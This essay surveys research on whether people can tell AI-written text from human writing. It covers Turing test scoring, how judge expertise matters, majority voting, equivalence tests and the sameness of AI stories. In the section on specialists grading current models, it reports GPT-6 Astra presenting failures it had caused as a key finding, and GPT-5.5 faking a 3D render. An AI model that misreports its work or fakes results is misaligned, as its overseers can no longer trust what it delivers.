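This design is closer to Turing's than the standard test is. His game began with a man pretending to be a woman while a real woman tried to help the interrogator. A machine then took the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The benchmark is thus a human impostor's success rate, so if men fooled 40% of interrogators, a machine would need to fool 40%. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025) adopts this scoring method and notes that in 1952 Turing also described a one-contestant version but said little about how it would work.

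Wellyanto and colleagues point out that Turing's prediction, that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, was separate from his criterion, which compares the machine with a human impostor. The prediction implies a 30% win rate for the machine, which is a poor pass mark because ELIZA nearly reached it, with 27% among online workers, and GPT-4.5 exceeded it overall without any persona. Jones and Bergen instead used 50%, the rate that guessing would produce. The two persona-prompted models met that standard, but the same models with the plain prompt did not do so reliably. Nobody has measured how often a human impostor would win in their game, so it is unknown which of their witnesses would meet Turing's criterion.

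### Intelligence or human likeness

Turing meant the imitation game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and he expected interrogators to ask about almost any subject. Jones and Bergen now think the test mainly measures human likeness, meaning how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of a person. On this view, GPT-4.5 could beat real people because some people fit that idea poorly. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models won by making the mistakes a person would make, whereas he thinks Turing had mathematical and logical ability in mind.

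Segersven and Henttonen define passing more narrowly, as being credible as a member of a particular social group, so the same model could pass in one group and fail in another. In an earlier test with rock climbers, a model used climbing slang and facts fluently but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Segersven and Henttonen also reject the old objection that passing requires only surface mimicry, because people normally need long experience of a community before they can talk like a member.

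The persona results support the human-likeness reading, because the prompt changed the outcome without making GPT-4.5 more intelligent. But working out what people find human takes some ability. Bergen thought that the models could act human but were worse at figuring out how to do it. In the Finnish test, GPT-5.2 wrote its own persona only after the researchers asked it to, and its instructions included not trying to seem intelligent.

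## How much does the judge's expertise matter?

A judge's expertise can come from training in the kind of writing being judged or from reading a lot of AI text. The MFA writers who disliked prompted AI prose, when general readers did not, had the first kind. Someone who edits a chatbot's drafts every day may have only the second. Many researchers recruit lecturers, surgeons or linguists as judges, assuming that people who know how their colleagues write will notice when a machine imitates them. These judges have usually done little better than guess, whereas one small group of heavy AI users was right about 95% of the time.

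### Rules of thumb that most people share

Most people have neither kind of expertise. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human Heuristics for AI-Generated Language Are Flawed*, ran six experiments with 4,600 people before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Participants read short online self-introductions and tried to tell whether a person or an AI had written each one. They failed, consistently taking first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics as signs of a human author, although these signs were unreliable. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, adds correct grammar and an informal tone to the list.

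Because people shared these assumptions, an AI could exploit them. Jakesch and colleagues showed that a system could produce text that people perceived as "more human than human", and suggested giving AI text a recognisable accent to counter this. The persona prompts that helped GPT-4.5 win its Turing tests worked the same way, but used slang instead of family anecdotes.

Judges may also lean one way when there is no right answer. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 251 people which of two opinion pieces on remote work was "written by a human". All the writers had used the same chatbot, and most had pasted its text almost unchanged. The only difference was that Tabach had warned one writer in each pair that software would scan the piece for AI. Judges picked the warned writer in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons, although the two groups' texts did not differ on any feature Tabach measured.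 Tabach concludes that the judges noticed a difference that the study did not measure. But the statistical test treated the choices as independent, even though they concerned only 41 documents by 21 writers, so a few documents that happened to sound human could account for the lead.

### Specialists judging texts from their own field

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI from human text, images or voices. Of 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%, and neither came from specialists. In one, 576 Hungarian adults correctly identified 66% of short narratives as written by a human or an AI. In the other, 21 women recognised whether they were chatting with an AI or a person 85% of the time if they knew beforehand that it might be a chatbot, and 52% of the time if they did not.

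Specialists' accuracy was mostly between 50% and 60%. Admissions readers at a medical school correctly classified about 56% of personal statements, and experienced oral surgeons about 54% of full manuscripts in their field. Trainee teachers scored 49.9% on student essays, and 45 psychologists and psychotherapists could not distinguish AI advice from an expert's. Sixty-three university lecturers did slightly better, recognising 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones (d′ of about 0.5).

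The review reports 28% accuracy for 20 English instructors judging translations, which makes the results look worse than they are. The figure is a hit rate, the share of machine translations they recognised. Without their verdicts on the human translations, we can't tell whether they misread the texts or favoured one answer.

The other is the definition of "clearly above 50%". Ramos calculated each margin of error from the number of judges (n), however many texts each of them read, so the lower end of the range exceeds 50% only if accuracy is above 0.5 + 0.98/√n. Twenty judges would have to score about 72% and eight judges about 85%, while two judges could not meet the threshold even with a perfect score. Just over half of the text studies had 21 judges or fewer. Two poetry critics who were both right, and two raters of physical therapy applications who scored 97% and 99%, therefore do not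 count as exceptions. The raters' scores are hard to dismiss, since the two also agreed closely with each other. The typical specialist was still close to guessing, but the review can't rule out that many were modestly better than chance.

Knowing how language works does not seem to help much either. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, describe a 2023 study by Casal and Kessler in which trained applied linguists could not reliably identify AI-written research abstracts. Yet AI writing can differ measurably from human writing in its vocabulary. Kendro and colleagues compared essays by 240 people with 120 essays by four ChatGPT models, all on the same exam question. They measured each essay's vocabulary in six ways, including its length and how evenly it spread its words. The AI essays differed from the human ones on all six measures,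 and the two newest models, o4-mini and GPT-4.5, differed most. The human writers' vocabulary did not vary significantly with education or native language.

### Judges who know AI text well

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested whether nine freelancers, all native English speakers, could tell human articles from AI ones. The human articles were under 1,000 words and came from American publications such as *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*. The AI articles had the same titles, subtitles and approximate lengths. The freelancers saw the articles one at a time, in random order, without knowing that they came in pairs. They labeled each one as human or AI, rated their confidence, highlighted the passages they took as evidence, and explained their decision in a paragraph. They received no training or feedback.

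In the first round, with 60 articles and GPT-4o as the AI, the four judges who never used AI for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones "AI". The other five, who often used AI for editing, copywriting or creative writing, labelled 93% of the AI articles and 3% of the human ones "AI". The first group's sensitivity (d′) was about 0.1 and the second group's about 3.3. The weaker judges still rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5, not far below the stronger judges' 4.39. They thought that uncommon words and a neutral tone suggested AI, and that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, whereas the frequent users knew that AI was more likely to do so.

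*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* covered a wider range of material, from tweets to essays, news and government reports. Nineteen native speakers, from final-year undergraduates to postdocs, judged 8,778 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages. All of them worked on language technology and were familiar with AI text. They usually saw a human text and an AI text side by side and had to pick the human one. For about half of the sets, they first looked at some labelled examples. Their average accuracy was 87.6%.

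| Judges | Relevant experience | Texts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 oral surgeons | Their own field | Manuscripts of about 2,500 words | 54% |
| 63 lecturers | University teaching | Academic excerpts | about 60% |
| 4 freelancers | No use of AI for writing | Articles under 1,000 words | 52% |
| 5 freelancers | Frequent use of AI for writing | Articles under 1,000 words | 95% |
| 19 researchers and students | Work on AI text | Tweets to government reports, mostly in pairs | 87.6% |

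Length alone cannot explain these differences, because the surgeons read the longest texts and scored close to chance. Exposure to AI text is the most likely explanation. The freelancers edit and write copy for a living, so their results alone cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of writing skill. The language researchers help to separate the two, since they knew AI text well but were not professional writers.

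The freelancers' result also comes from a small, selected group. Only one of the first five judges was nearly perfect, so Russell and colleagues recruited four more people with a similar background. All four did well, which is unlikely to be luck, but five people are too few to show how common the skill is among the many who now write with AI. Having to justify every verdict in writing probably also helped by preventing skimming.

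The 87.6% is partly a result of showing the texts side by side. It corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 1.6, and judges with that sensitivity would be right about 79% of the time if they saw one text at a time. The 87.6% is also an average of very different results. Accuracy was 100% for Russian news articles and 99.8% for English peer reviews, but 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% for tweets in Arabic dialects, which the judge saw one at a time. Models train on a great deal of Wikipedia and can imitate it closely, while a tweet contains too little text to judge. Most sets had only one judge, so some of the variation may come from differences between judges rather than the material.

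### Which cues survive editing

Five differences stood out across the nine languages. Human texts had more concrete detail, such as names, dates and figures, and more regional and religious nuance. They also varied more in length, structure and mood. AI texts tended to have lists, headings and bold text, and sometimes slipped into another language.

The formatting cue may come partly from how the researchers built the datasets. They note that collecting and converting the human texts may have removed the layout and left plain blocks. A judge who relied on this cue would have recognised how the data was prepared, and would have lost the advantage if both texts had been in one format.

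The experienced judges then wrote new prompts asking the models to avoid the differences they had noticed, and repeated the test on 13 datasets. Their accuracy fell to 72.5%, which was still far better than guessing, and d′ fell from about 1.6 to about 0.8 (the comparison is rough because the first average covers all 16 datasets). The judges thought the new prompts closed the gap fully or partly in about half of the cases. Cultural nuance and variety were the hardest to add. The models' peer reviews, for example, were still uniform in length and formulaic in structure.

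The freelancers were more reliable as a group than individually. Russell and colleagues ran four more rounds of 60 articles, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased GPT-4o text, OpenAI's o1-pro, and o1-pro with instructions to avoid the signs that the judges had listed. Across all five rounds, the majority verdict of the five frequent users was wrong about one of the 300 articles. But as the rounds got harder, their average individual accuracy fell from 95% in the first to 83% in the last.

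One judge accounted for about three-quarters of the average decline, while two others lost 10 to 13 points each. This judge caught 93% of the paraphrased articles, 17% of the o1-pro articles and none of the edited ones. The judge had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. Another frequent user, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on typical AI words, mislabelled 30% of the human articles as AI in the Claude round. Some people therefore learn the habits of a particular model from exposure to AI text, which can mislead them when the model changes.

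The judges cited word choice most often, in 53% of their explanations, compared with 36% for sentence structure, 25% for grammar and punctuation and 24% for originality. When o1-pro was instructed to avoid the listed signs, 42% of the correct explanations mentioned vocabulary, compared with 57% for ordinary o1-pro text. The judges could still use features of the whole article, such as quotations that all sounded alike, a predictable structure and a lack of surprises. Their confidence also fell, and 15% of verdicts in the last round had the lowest possible confidence rating.

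Paraphrasing the AI text did not make it harder for these readers to detect. Their correct explanations mentioned typical AI vocabulary 88% of the time after paraphrasing, up from 70% before, presumably because the paraphrasing software tends to use the same words. Using a model to normalise the texts could therefore mislead experienced readers in particular, because it would add typical AI wording to the human text too.

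All of these models are from 2024 and early 2025, and the same readers might do better or worse against a model from late 2026.

### Training judges and pooling their verdicts

The frequent users taught themselves without feedback, and readers of Turing test transcripts also improved slightly without it. Labelled examples should help more, and in the nine-language study, judges were more accurate and confident when they saw some beforehand. But the sets of text judged with examples were mostly different from those judged without, which weakens the evidence that examples help. Only two kinds of text, both Chinese, were judged both ways. On questions and answers, judges scored 99.6% without examples and 100% with them. On student essays, they scored 97% and 98%, though the test format also differed. Judges scored so high without examples that they had little room to improve.

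Written advice may teach less than practice does. Russell and colleagues turned their judges' reasons into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o to use in classifying the articles. The share of AI articles it caught rose from 71% to 76%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 6.7% to 8.7%. On the edited o1-pro articles, the share it caught fell from 7% to 3%. People might learn more from the guidebook than GPT-4o did, but the study did not run the natural test of giving it to the four weak judges.

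*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) proposes a different teaching method. Its software marks passages that suggest a human or AI author and explains why, so that users can learn the signs as they read. No one has yet tested whether people who use it become better judges.

Pooling is better understood, because it follows from probability. Suppose five judges work independently and each is right with probability p. The chance that at least three are right is

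p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

| Accuracy of each judge | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 41% | 35% |
| 55% | 59% | 65% |
| 75% | 90% | 98% |
| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The five frequent users averaged about 91% over all the articles. If their errors were independent, a majority vote would be wrong on about two of the 300 articles, and it was wrong on one. Their errors were close to independent because they looked for different things. One noticed that AI articles kept using the same first names for invented people, while another focused on whether quotations sounded natural. The others could therefore outvote the one judge whom o1-pro fooled.

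The first row of the table describes judges who share a false belief, such as that a mention of family proves a human author. A panel of fifteen such judges is more likely to be wrong than a panel of five. Even when judges are slightly better than chance, accuracy improves slowly as the panel grows. A researcher who wants to know whether texts can be told apart would therefore do better to find a few experienced readers than to recruit a large crowd. Experienced readers cost more per person, at about $865 for each judge who read all 300 articles.

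Pooled accuracy also measures something different from average accuracy. A majority verdict that is right 99% of the time shows that the texts contain enough evidence to identify their source, but not that a single reader would notice it.

### Preferences of judges who know the difference

Ten of the annotators in the nine-language study also chose a favourite among the human text and the two AI versions, and picked the human one about half the time. They generally preferred the human text when they could easily recognise it, as with Chinese essays. When they were unsure, as with Russian and Arabic summaries, they preferred AI text in at least two-thirds of cases.

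The researchers interpret this as a leaning towards AI text whenever the source is unclear. But two of the three texts were by AI, so a judge choosing at random would pick an AI text two-thirds of the time. Judges who chose AI text about that often may have had no preference. Choosing the human text half of the time is well above the one-third expected by chance.

The link between recognising human text and liking it is clearer, but its cause is uncertain. One Russian judge identified every human news article and preferred the human text, while two colleagues with middling accuracy preferred the AI text. The researchers suggest that people favour writing by other people once they recognise it. But readers who notice the vague detail and formulaic structure of AI text may dislike those qualities whatever the label. Swapping the labels, as in the experiment with Queneau's styles, could distinguish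 between the two explanations.

The annotators' comments on the Chinese essays support the second explanation to some extent. They found the human essays more coherent and sincere, and the AI essays verbose, with abrupt transitions and a lecturing tone. But on 100 questions that called for emotional support, three of four annotators preferred the AI's answers, even though human and AI texts were easy to tell apart in the Chinese sets. Some of the human answers, which came from the website Zhihu, were mean-spirited.

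### Specialists grading current models

Specialists have also judged newer models, though not always in blind comparisons. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave models tasks from its own work and graded the results against the rubric it uses for employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best in October, each meeting 65% of the rubric on average. A score of 100% would have meant that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

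The graders measured the AI's work against a standard instead of choosing between unlabelled human and AI versions, so this was not a blind comparison. Knowing that a machine did the work could have made them harsher, as labels did for readers of fiction. The rubric also has no score for Epoch's employees on the same tasks, so the 65% can't be converted into a win rate.

Some of the faults, however, do not depend on the label. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A blind reader who knew how such experiments work would also have objected, though the report might have convinced a reader who didn't. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart is a less certain case, because the verdict on it rests partly on Epoch's house style.

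Judges can't detect other faults from the finished product alone. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a 3D render faked by GPT-5.5, which a judge could catch only by opening the project and inspecting its geometry. An AI judge that can't operate the software reliably would miss it, and so would a human specialist who looked only at the picture. In such work, expertise helps only if judges get the project files and enough time to inspect them.

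The human standard matters here as much as it did for poems and medical advice. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, so the average covers only tasks AI had not yet mastered. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, again with six models. None met the standard for employees, not even GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

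## When does "indistinguishable" describe the AI, and when the test?

Russell and colleagues gave all nine of their freelancers the same 60 articles. Four could not tell GPT-4o's articles from published journalism, and five almost always could. If the researchers had hired only those four, they could have reported that the articles were indistinguishable, and many readers would have taken this as a fact about GPT-4o.

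People use the word for three different claims:

1. These judges could not tell these texts apart.
2. No available judge could tell them apart.
3. The texts do not differ.

A result near 50% supports only the claim that the judges tested could not tell these AI and human samples apart. The claim that nobody could tell them apart needs evidence from better judges. A blind comparison can refute the claim that the AI and human samples do not differ at all, but it cannot prove it.

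### The best possible judge

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes an ideal judge who knows how often a human source and an AI source would each produce any given text. Shown one text, this judge picks the likelier source, and goes wrong only with texts that both could have produced. If the two sources are equally common, then

best possible accuracy = ½ (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is 0 if each text is as likely to come from one as from the other, and 1 if no text could come from both. At a TV of 0.4, a judge can tell the sources apart with at most 70% accuracy.

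No real judge can beat the ideal one, so a judge's success gives a minimum for the total variation distance (TV). For texts shown one at a time, that minimum is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. Apart from sampling error, it is about 0.05 for the four weaker freelancers and about 0.9 for the five stronger ones. Both groups read the same articles, so the higher figure is the better guide to how much the articles differed. A judge who scores 50% gives a minimum of 0, which is consistent with any value of TV.

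The third claim is also vague until somebody says which human writing the AI's text is supposed to match. Schnell points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist on a fifteenth draft and a scientist writing in a second language write differently. An AI could match one of them and differ plainly from the others.

Sometimes a score near 50% doesn't support even the first claim. In *Who Wrote This Line?* (2026), four readers with over ten years of schooling in classical Chinese poetry and literature averaged 51% accuracy on 600 poems each, which the researchers call very close to guessing. But the readers recognised 67% to 76% of the AI poems and only 9% to 21% of the human ones. All four chose "AI" more often for human poems than for AI poems. If both kinds of poem count equally, their average accuracy was 43%, so they probably noticed a difference and misread it. However, the published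 rates are not fully consistent with four people reading the same poems, so the figures need some caution.

### Why 45% is not a tie

Against students, the persona-prompted LLaMa won 49 of its 108 Turing test games, or 45.4%. The standard error is

√(0.454 × 0.546 / 108) = 0.048

The 95% interval for LLaMa's win rate is about 36% to 55%. It includes 50%, so the result does not differ significantly from guessing. It also includes 40%, at which interrogators would pick the real person three times in five. If LLaMa's true win rate were 40%, a test with 108 games would fail to detect the difference from 50% almost half the time.

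A non-significant result shows only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no difference. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) found "no effect" in more than a hundred articles in one psychology journal, almost all of which based the claim on a non-significant result. The same mistake appears in studies of AI text. Ramos lists a study in which eight spine surgery faculty and fellows "could not distinguish" AI personal statements from human ones, and another in which seven instructors struggled to tell machine-generated student questions from a comparison set.

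Large studies can have the problem too. For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 people. Ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly (p = .38), and the researchers concluded that machine text is "indistinguishable from human writing regardless of model size or family". But machines wrote about 98% of the fragments. If the judgments divided in the same proportion, only about 46 concerned human text. With that few, the study would have missed a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation more than half the time. A difference that size is enough for people to identify the machine text in 57% of side-by-side pairs. The researchers acknowledge that a balanced set would have been stronger.

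People who said they were familiar with fake news identified sources more accurately (r = .35). Because 98% of the text was machine-written, a tendency to answer "machine" could explain this correlation even if none of them could tell the sources apart.

### Showing that a difference is small

No experiment can show that a difference is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is too small to matter. Drug researchers developed the method to check whether a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The researcher fixes a margin in advance, such as 5 percentage points either side of 50%, and runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Both tests pass at the 5% level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

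An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test together have four possible outcomes. The first two rows of the table are real results, and the last two are invented. The second row comes from Tabach, who compared two groups of writers using the same chatbot.

| Result | 90% interval | Shown to differ from 50%? | Shown to be within 5 points of 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 of 108 (45.4%) | 37.5% to 53.2% | No | No |
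| 917 of 1,999 (45.9%) | 44.0% to 47.7% | Yes | No |
| 2,400 of 5,000 (48%) | 46.8% to 49.2% | Yes | Yes |
| 505 of 1,000 (50.5%) | 47.9% to 53.1% | No | Yes |

The first two percentages are almost the same, and the conclusions differ only because the number of judgments does. Tabach's judgments were not really independent, so the second interval should be wider. In the third row, judges can tell the texts apart, but so rarely that a researcher might reasonably ignore the effect.

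With 108 games, LLaMa could not have passed this test even by winning exactly half of them, because the 90% interval would have run from 42% to 58%. Lakens gives a formula for the number of judgments needed when the true difference is zero. For a single win rate compared with 50%, it becomes

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / Δ²

Here Δ is the margin in standard deviations. One choice between two texts has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so a 5-point margin gives Δ = 0.1. z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% significance level, and z₂ is 1.282 for an 80% chance of passing. The test therefore needs (1.645 + 1.282)²/0.1², or about 860, independent judgments.

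If the true rate is exactly 50%, a 10-point margin requires about 215 judgments and a 3-point margin about 2,400. If the true rate were 48%, a researcher would need about 1,700 judgments to have the same chance of showing that it lies within 5 points of 50%.

Judgments are rarely independent, so a test usually needs more of them. Suppose 860 independent judgments would be enough, and 43 people judge 20 pairs each. If any two judgments by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the test needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many judgments, or almost 1,700. Reusing texts also reduces precision. If win rates varied between pairs as much as in the New York Times quiz, the test would need at least about 22 pairs to be precise enough, however many people read them.

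Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, also describes methods that compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A win rate of exactly 50% predicts LLaMa's 49 wins about five times as well as the hypothesis that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. But a rate of 45% predicts the same result 1.6 times as well as 50% does. The first comparison makes a tie look better than it is because its alternative gives weight to rates such as 5% and 95%, which nobody expected.

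Passing an equivalence test still supports only the first claim, because a better judge might score 90% on the same texts.

### How to find out which it is

The test first needs a sensitivity control, such as Jones and Bergen's use of ELIZA. They accept that passing their test means "confirming the null hypothesis", but argue that ELIZA's poor win rate shows that interrogators could detect a difference. ELIZA won only 18% of its games against students, which does rule out interrogators who simply guessed. But a test that detects so large a gap may still miss one of 5 or 10 points.

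A subtler control would replace one in five AI texts with a weak model's text. If judges spot the weak texts 90% of the time and guess on the rest, their overall accuracy will be 58%. An experiment that can't distinguish 58% from 50% is too small, or its judges are too careless, to support a claim of near equality.

Next, the researcher keeps the same texts but uses stronger judges, moving from lay readers to specialists in the kind of writing, then to people with long experience of AI text, and finally to AI-text classifiers. A short training course is a poor substitute for that experience. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites earlier work with GPT-3 text in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

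People sometimes detect AI writing better than classifiers do. When o1-pro wrote 30 articles under instructions to avoid the usual signs of AI, a majority of Russell and colleagues' five frequent users correctly identified every article. GPTZero caught 47% and Binoculars, an open-source classifier, caught 7%. A classifier's failure to detect AI text is therefore no more conclusive than a person's.

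A classifier can also succeed for the wrong reason. Schnell recounts a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven classifiers wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written. The rate fell to 12% after ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, because the classifiers relied partly on how predictable the wording was. Another team built classifiers specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a standardised test. These separated human from ChatGPT text almost perfectly, with no sign of bias against non-native speakers. Researchers should therefore report how often a classifier flags the human texts in their own experiment.

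The researcher then keeps the same kind of judge and removes cues one at a time, randomly assigning judges to the versions. Length could go first, then layout, typos and stock phrases. This can miss the effect of overlapping cues. If AI texts are both longer and tidier, judges may switch to tidiness once length is removed, and their accuracy may hardly change. Restoring each cue separately to the fully stripped texts would show how much it helps judges on its own.

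In a preference test, judges should also guess the source of each text, but only after choosing, because asking earlier invites them to choose whichever text they think is human. If judges who guessed correctly preferred the human text and those who guessed wrongly preferred the AI's, their preferences and their beliefs about origin are connected, but either could have influenced the other. If judges preferred the same text whatever they guessed, the text's own qualities better explain the preference.

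The table gives invented results for an identification test with side-by-side pairs. Each figure is the percentage of correct choices in about 1,000 independent judgments, so a result 3 points from 50% could be luck. The control is a weak chatbot, judged by lay readers.

| Control | Lay readers | Experienced readers | Classifier | Lay readers, cues removed | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
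| 52 | 50 | 51 | 53 | 50 | The test detects nothing, perhaps because the texts are too short |
| 90 | 51 | 91 | 97 | 50 | The texts differ, and lay readers miss it |
| 90 | 51 | 52 | 96 | 50 | The texts differ in ways that only software picks up |
| 90 | 70 | 92 | 97 | 52 | Lay readers relied on the cues that the researcher removed |
| 90 | 32 | 90 | 97 | 49 | Lay readers noticed a cue and misread it |
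| 90 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 50 | No judge found a difference in texts of this kind and length |

Only the last row comes close to describing the AI, and even that conclusion applies only to the judges, texts and lengths tested. Russell and colleagues' articles belong in the second row. GPT-4.5 with its persona resembles the fifth, since interrogators usually picked it over the real person as the human, but a classifier usually identified it as AI. The fine-tuned imitations of famous authors would fit the last row if classifiers were the only judges, because Pangram flagged one in 30. But people preferred those excerpts too consistently to have seen no difference.

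### Why one text can pass when a hundred would not

Suppose a machine can produce only one sentence, and it is a good one. A judge who sees it beside a human sentence has no reason to suspect it. *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) uses this example to show that a judge who does not know what else a model would write makes as many errors with this machine as with a perfect imitator.

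They tested the idea on AI-written news headlines, among other texts. Twenty people rated how typical each of 200 headlines seemed, half of them human and half by the model. The researchers then calculated how well a classifier could separate the two kinds from the ratings alone, and how well it could do with the ratings plus the probability that the model gave each headline. They also varied the model's temperature, a setting that makes it stick more closely to its likeliest words when it is low. Their scores convert to these accuracies:

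| Model's setting | Human ratings alone | Ratings plus the model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Normal temperature (1.0) | 71% | 74% |
| Low temperature (0.7) | 54% | 87% |

Lowering the temperature made the headlines look almost human to the raters, but much easier to identify for a classifier with access to the model's probabilities. Individual headlines improved because the model avoided unlikely wording. For example, it assigned almost no probability to the human headline "NFL's Bills shake up front office", since "front office" is an unusual way to refer to a team's president and manager. Hashimoto and colleagues conclude that a score based on limited information can show that a model is poor but "cannot certify that it is good". The model dates from 2018 and each text was a single sentence, but the argument does not depend on either.

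Experienced readers have something like the extra column of information, because they have already read a lot of AI text. They can recognise a name or phrase in one article that would look ordinary to someone seeing it for the first time.

Judging a collection of texts also helps when each text contains only a little evidence. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the number of texts an ideal judge needs grows in proportion to 1/δ², where δ is the total variation distance for one text. If δ is 0.1, the ideal judge of a single text is right 55% of the time. On the bell-curve model of sensitivity, 25 independent texts from the same source would raise this to about 73%, and 100 texts to about 90%. Halving δ to 0.05 quadruples the number of texts needed. More texts would fail to help only if both sources were equally likely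 to produce any given text.

Chakraborty and colleagues have in mind a social media account with many posts. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that their result assumes independent texts and full knowledge of how both the human and the AI write. A teacher with one essay from each student has neither several independent texts by the same writer nor that knowledge.

Recent models' stories often repeat the same words. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) generated 20,000 stories with four current models and five prompts, and found that 11 words appeared in 88.3% of them. The words, which are uncommon in published literature, include the names Elias, Mara and Elara, as well as "lighthouse" and "clockmaker". A reader who saw only one of these stories would have no reason to object to them. Using only five prompts must have increased the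 repetition, but it cannot explain why different models used the same names.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) used a wider range of prompts, taken from a Reddit forum where people post story ideas for others to write. Human evaluators and three automatic methods rated stories by ten models as more alike than the human ones. The strongest models' stories individually resembled human stories but varied much less from one another. In a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, cited in *Narrative Flattening* (2026), AI assistance improved people's individual stories but made them less diverse as a set.

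Researchers dispute how strong the effect is outside fiction. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that different models gave strikingly similar answers to 100 open-ended questions. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the study compared these answers with answers to unrelated questions, which makes any two answers to the same question look alike. They found that this comparison accounts for much of the measured similarity, but not all of it, and that better prompts reliably increase variety. By contrast, Thennal D K and Hatzel found that telling models what to avoid did little to make stories more varied.

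Human answers to the same questions are a fairer baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made that comparison in several languages and found that models' answers formed dense clusters, whereas human answers were spread thinly over the same region. This pattern comes from a simplified map of the answers' meanings, which can hide some differences, but it fits the main result. Any single AI answer lies where a human answer might, and only the clustering distinguishes AI answers from human ones.

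Comparing collections can also be unfair, because a hundred human stories usually have a hundred authors, while a hundred AI stories may come from one model. One novelist's stories also share names, settings and habits. Comparing the model with many authors is right for studying what happens when a magazine fills its pages with AI fiction. To test whether a model writes with as much variety as a good writer, the researcher should compare it with one person's collected work.

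### Are ordinary readers the judges who matter?

Most texts go to ordinary readers, so one could argue that a difference only specialists notice doesn't matter. The economics blog Marginal Revolution took roughly this view of the poems in Porter and Machery's study, writing that people's poor taste does not much reduce the importance of the result.

The argument is largely right for questions about demand. A publisher who wants to know whether AI imitations would take sales from an author should ask the people who buy such books, so the lay judges' 70% preference for the fine-tuned excerpts matters more here than the experts' 58%. But the judges should be actual customers. Porter and Machery's readers seldom read poetry, so a poetry publisher can learn little from them about the people who buy it. Customers also read more than one text, and someone who enjoys one rhyming AI poem may be bored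 by the twentieth. A test with single poems would not reveal that.

Ordinary people are also the right judges of whether a fake message would deceive its recipients. The test subjects should resemble those recipients and preferably not be warned that an AI may be involved. An expert's ability to spot the fake doesn't protect someone who never consults an expert, but it can help where readers share what they notice, as in online book reviews. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* studied Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, and notes that readers of books about AI probably include many frequent AI users. One such reader could warn every later customer, but reviewers who can't recognise AI text can also wrongly accuse a human author.

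The argument fails when the question is about skill. People were more willing to act on GPT-4o's legal answers than on the lawyers', but their willingness doesn't show that the answers were legally correct. Similarly, a reader mistaking Eliot's satire for incoherent machine output doesn't show that ChatGPT can write satire.

If literature has no equivalent of the law, and a poem is good when readers enjoy it, then ordinary readers decide which poems are better. They still don't decide whether the poems are indistinguishable, because that depends on whether a difference exists. Davis separated most of the AI poems from the human ones with a rule about stanzas and rhyme.
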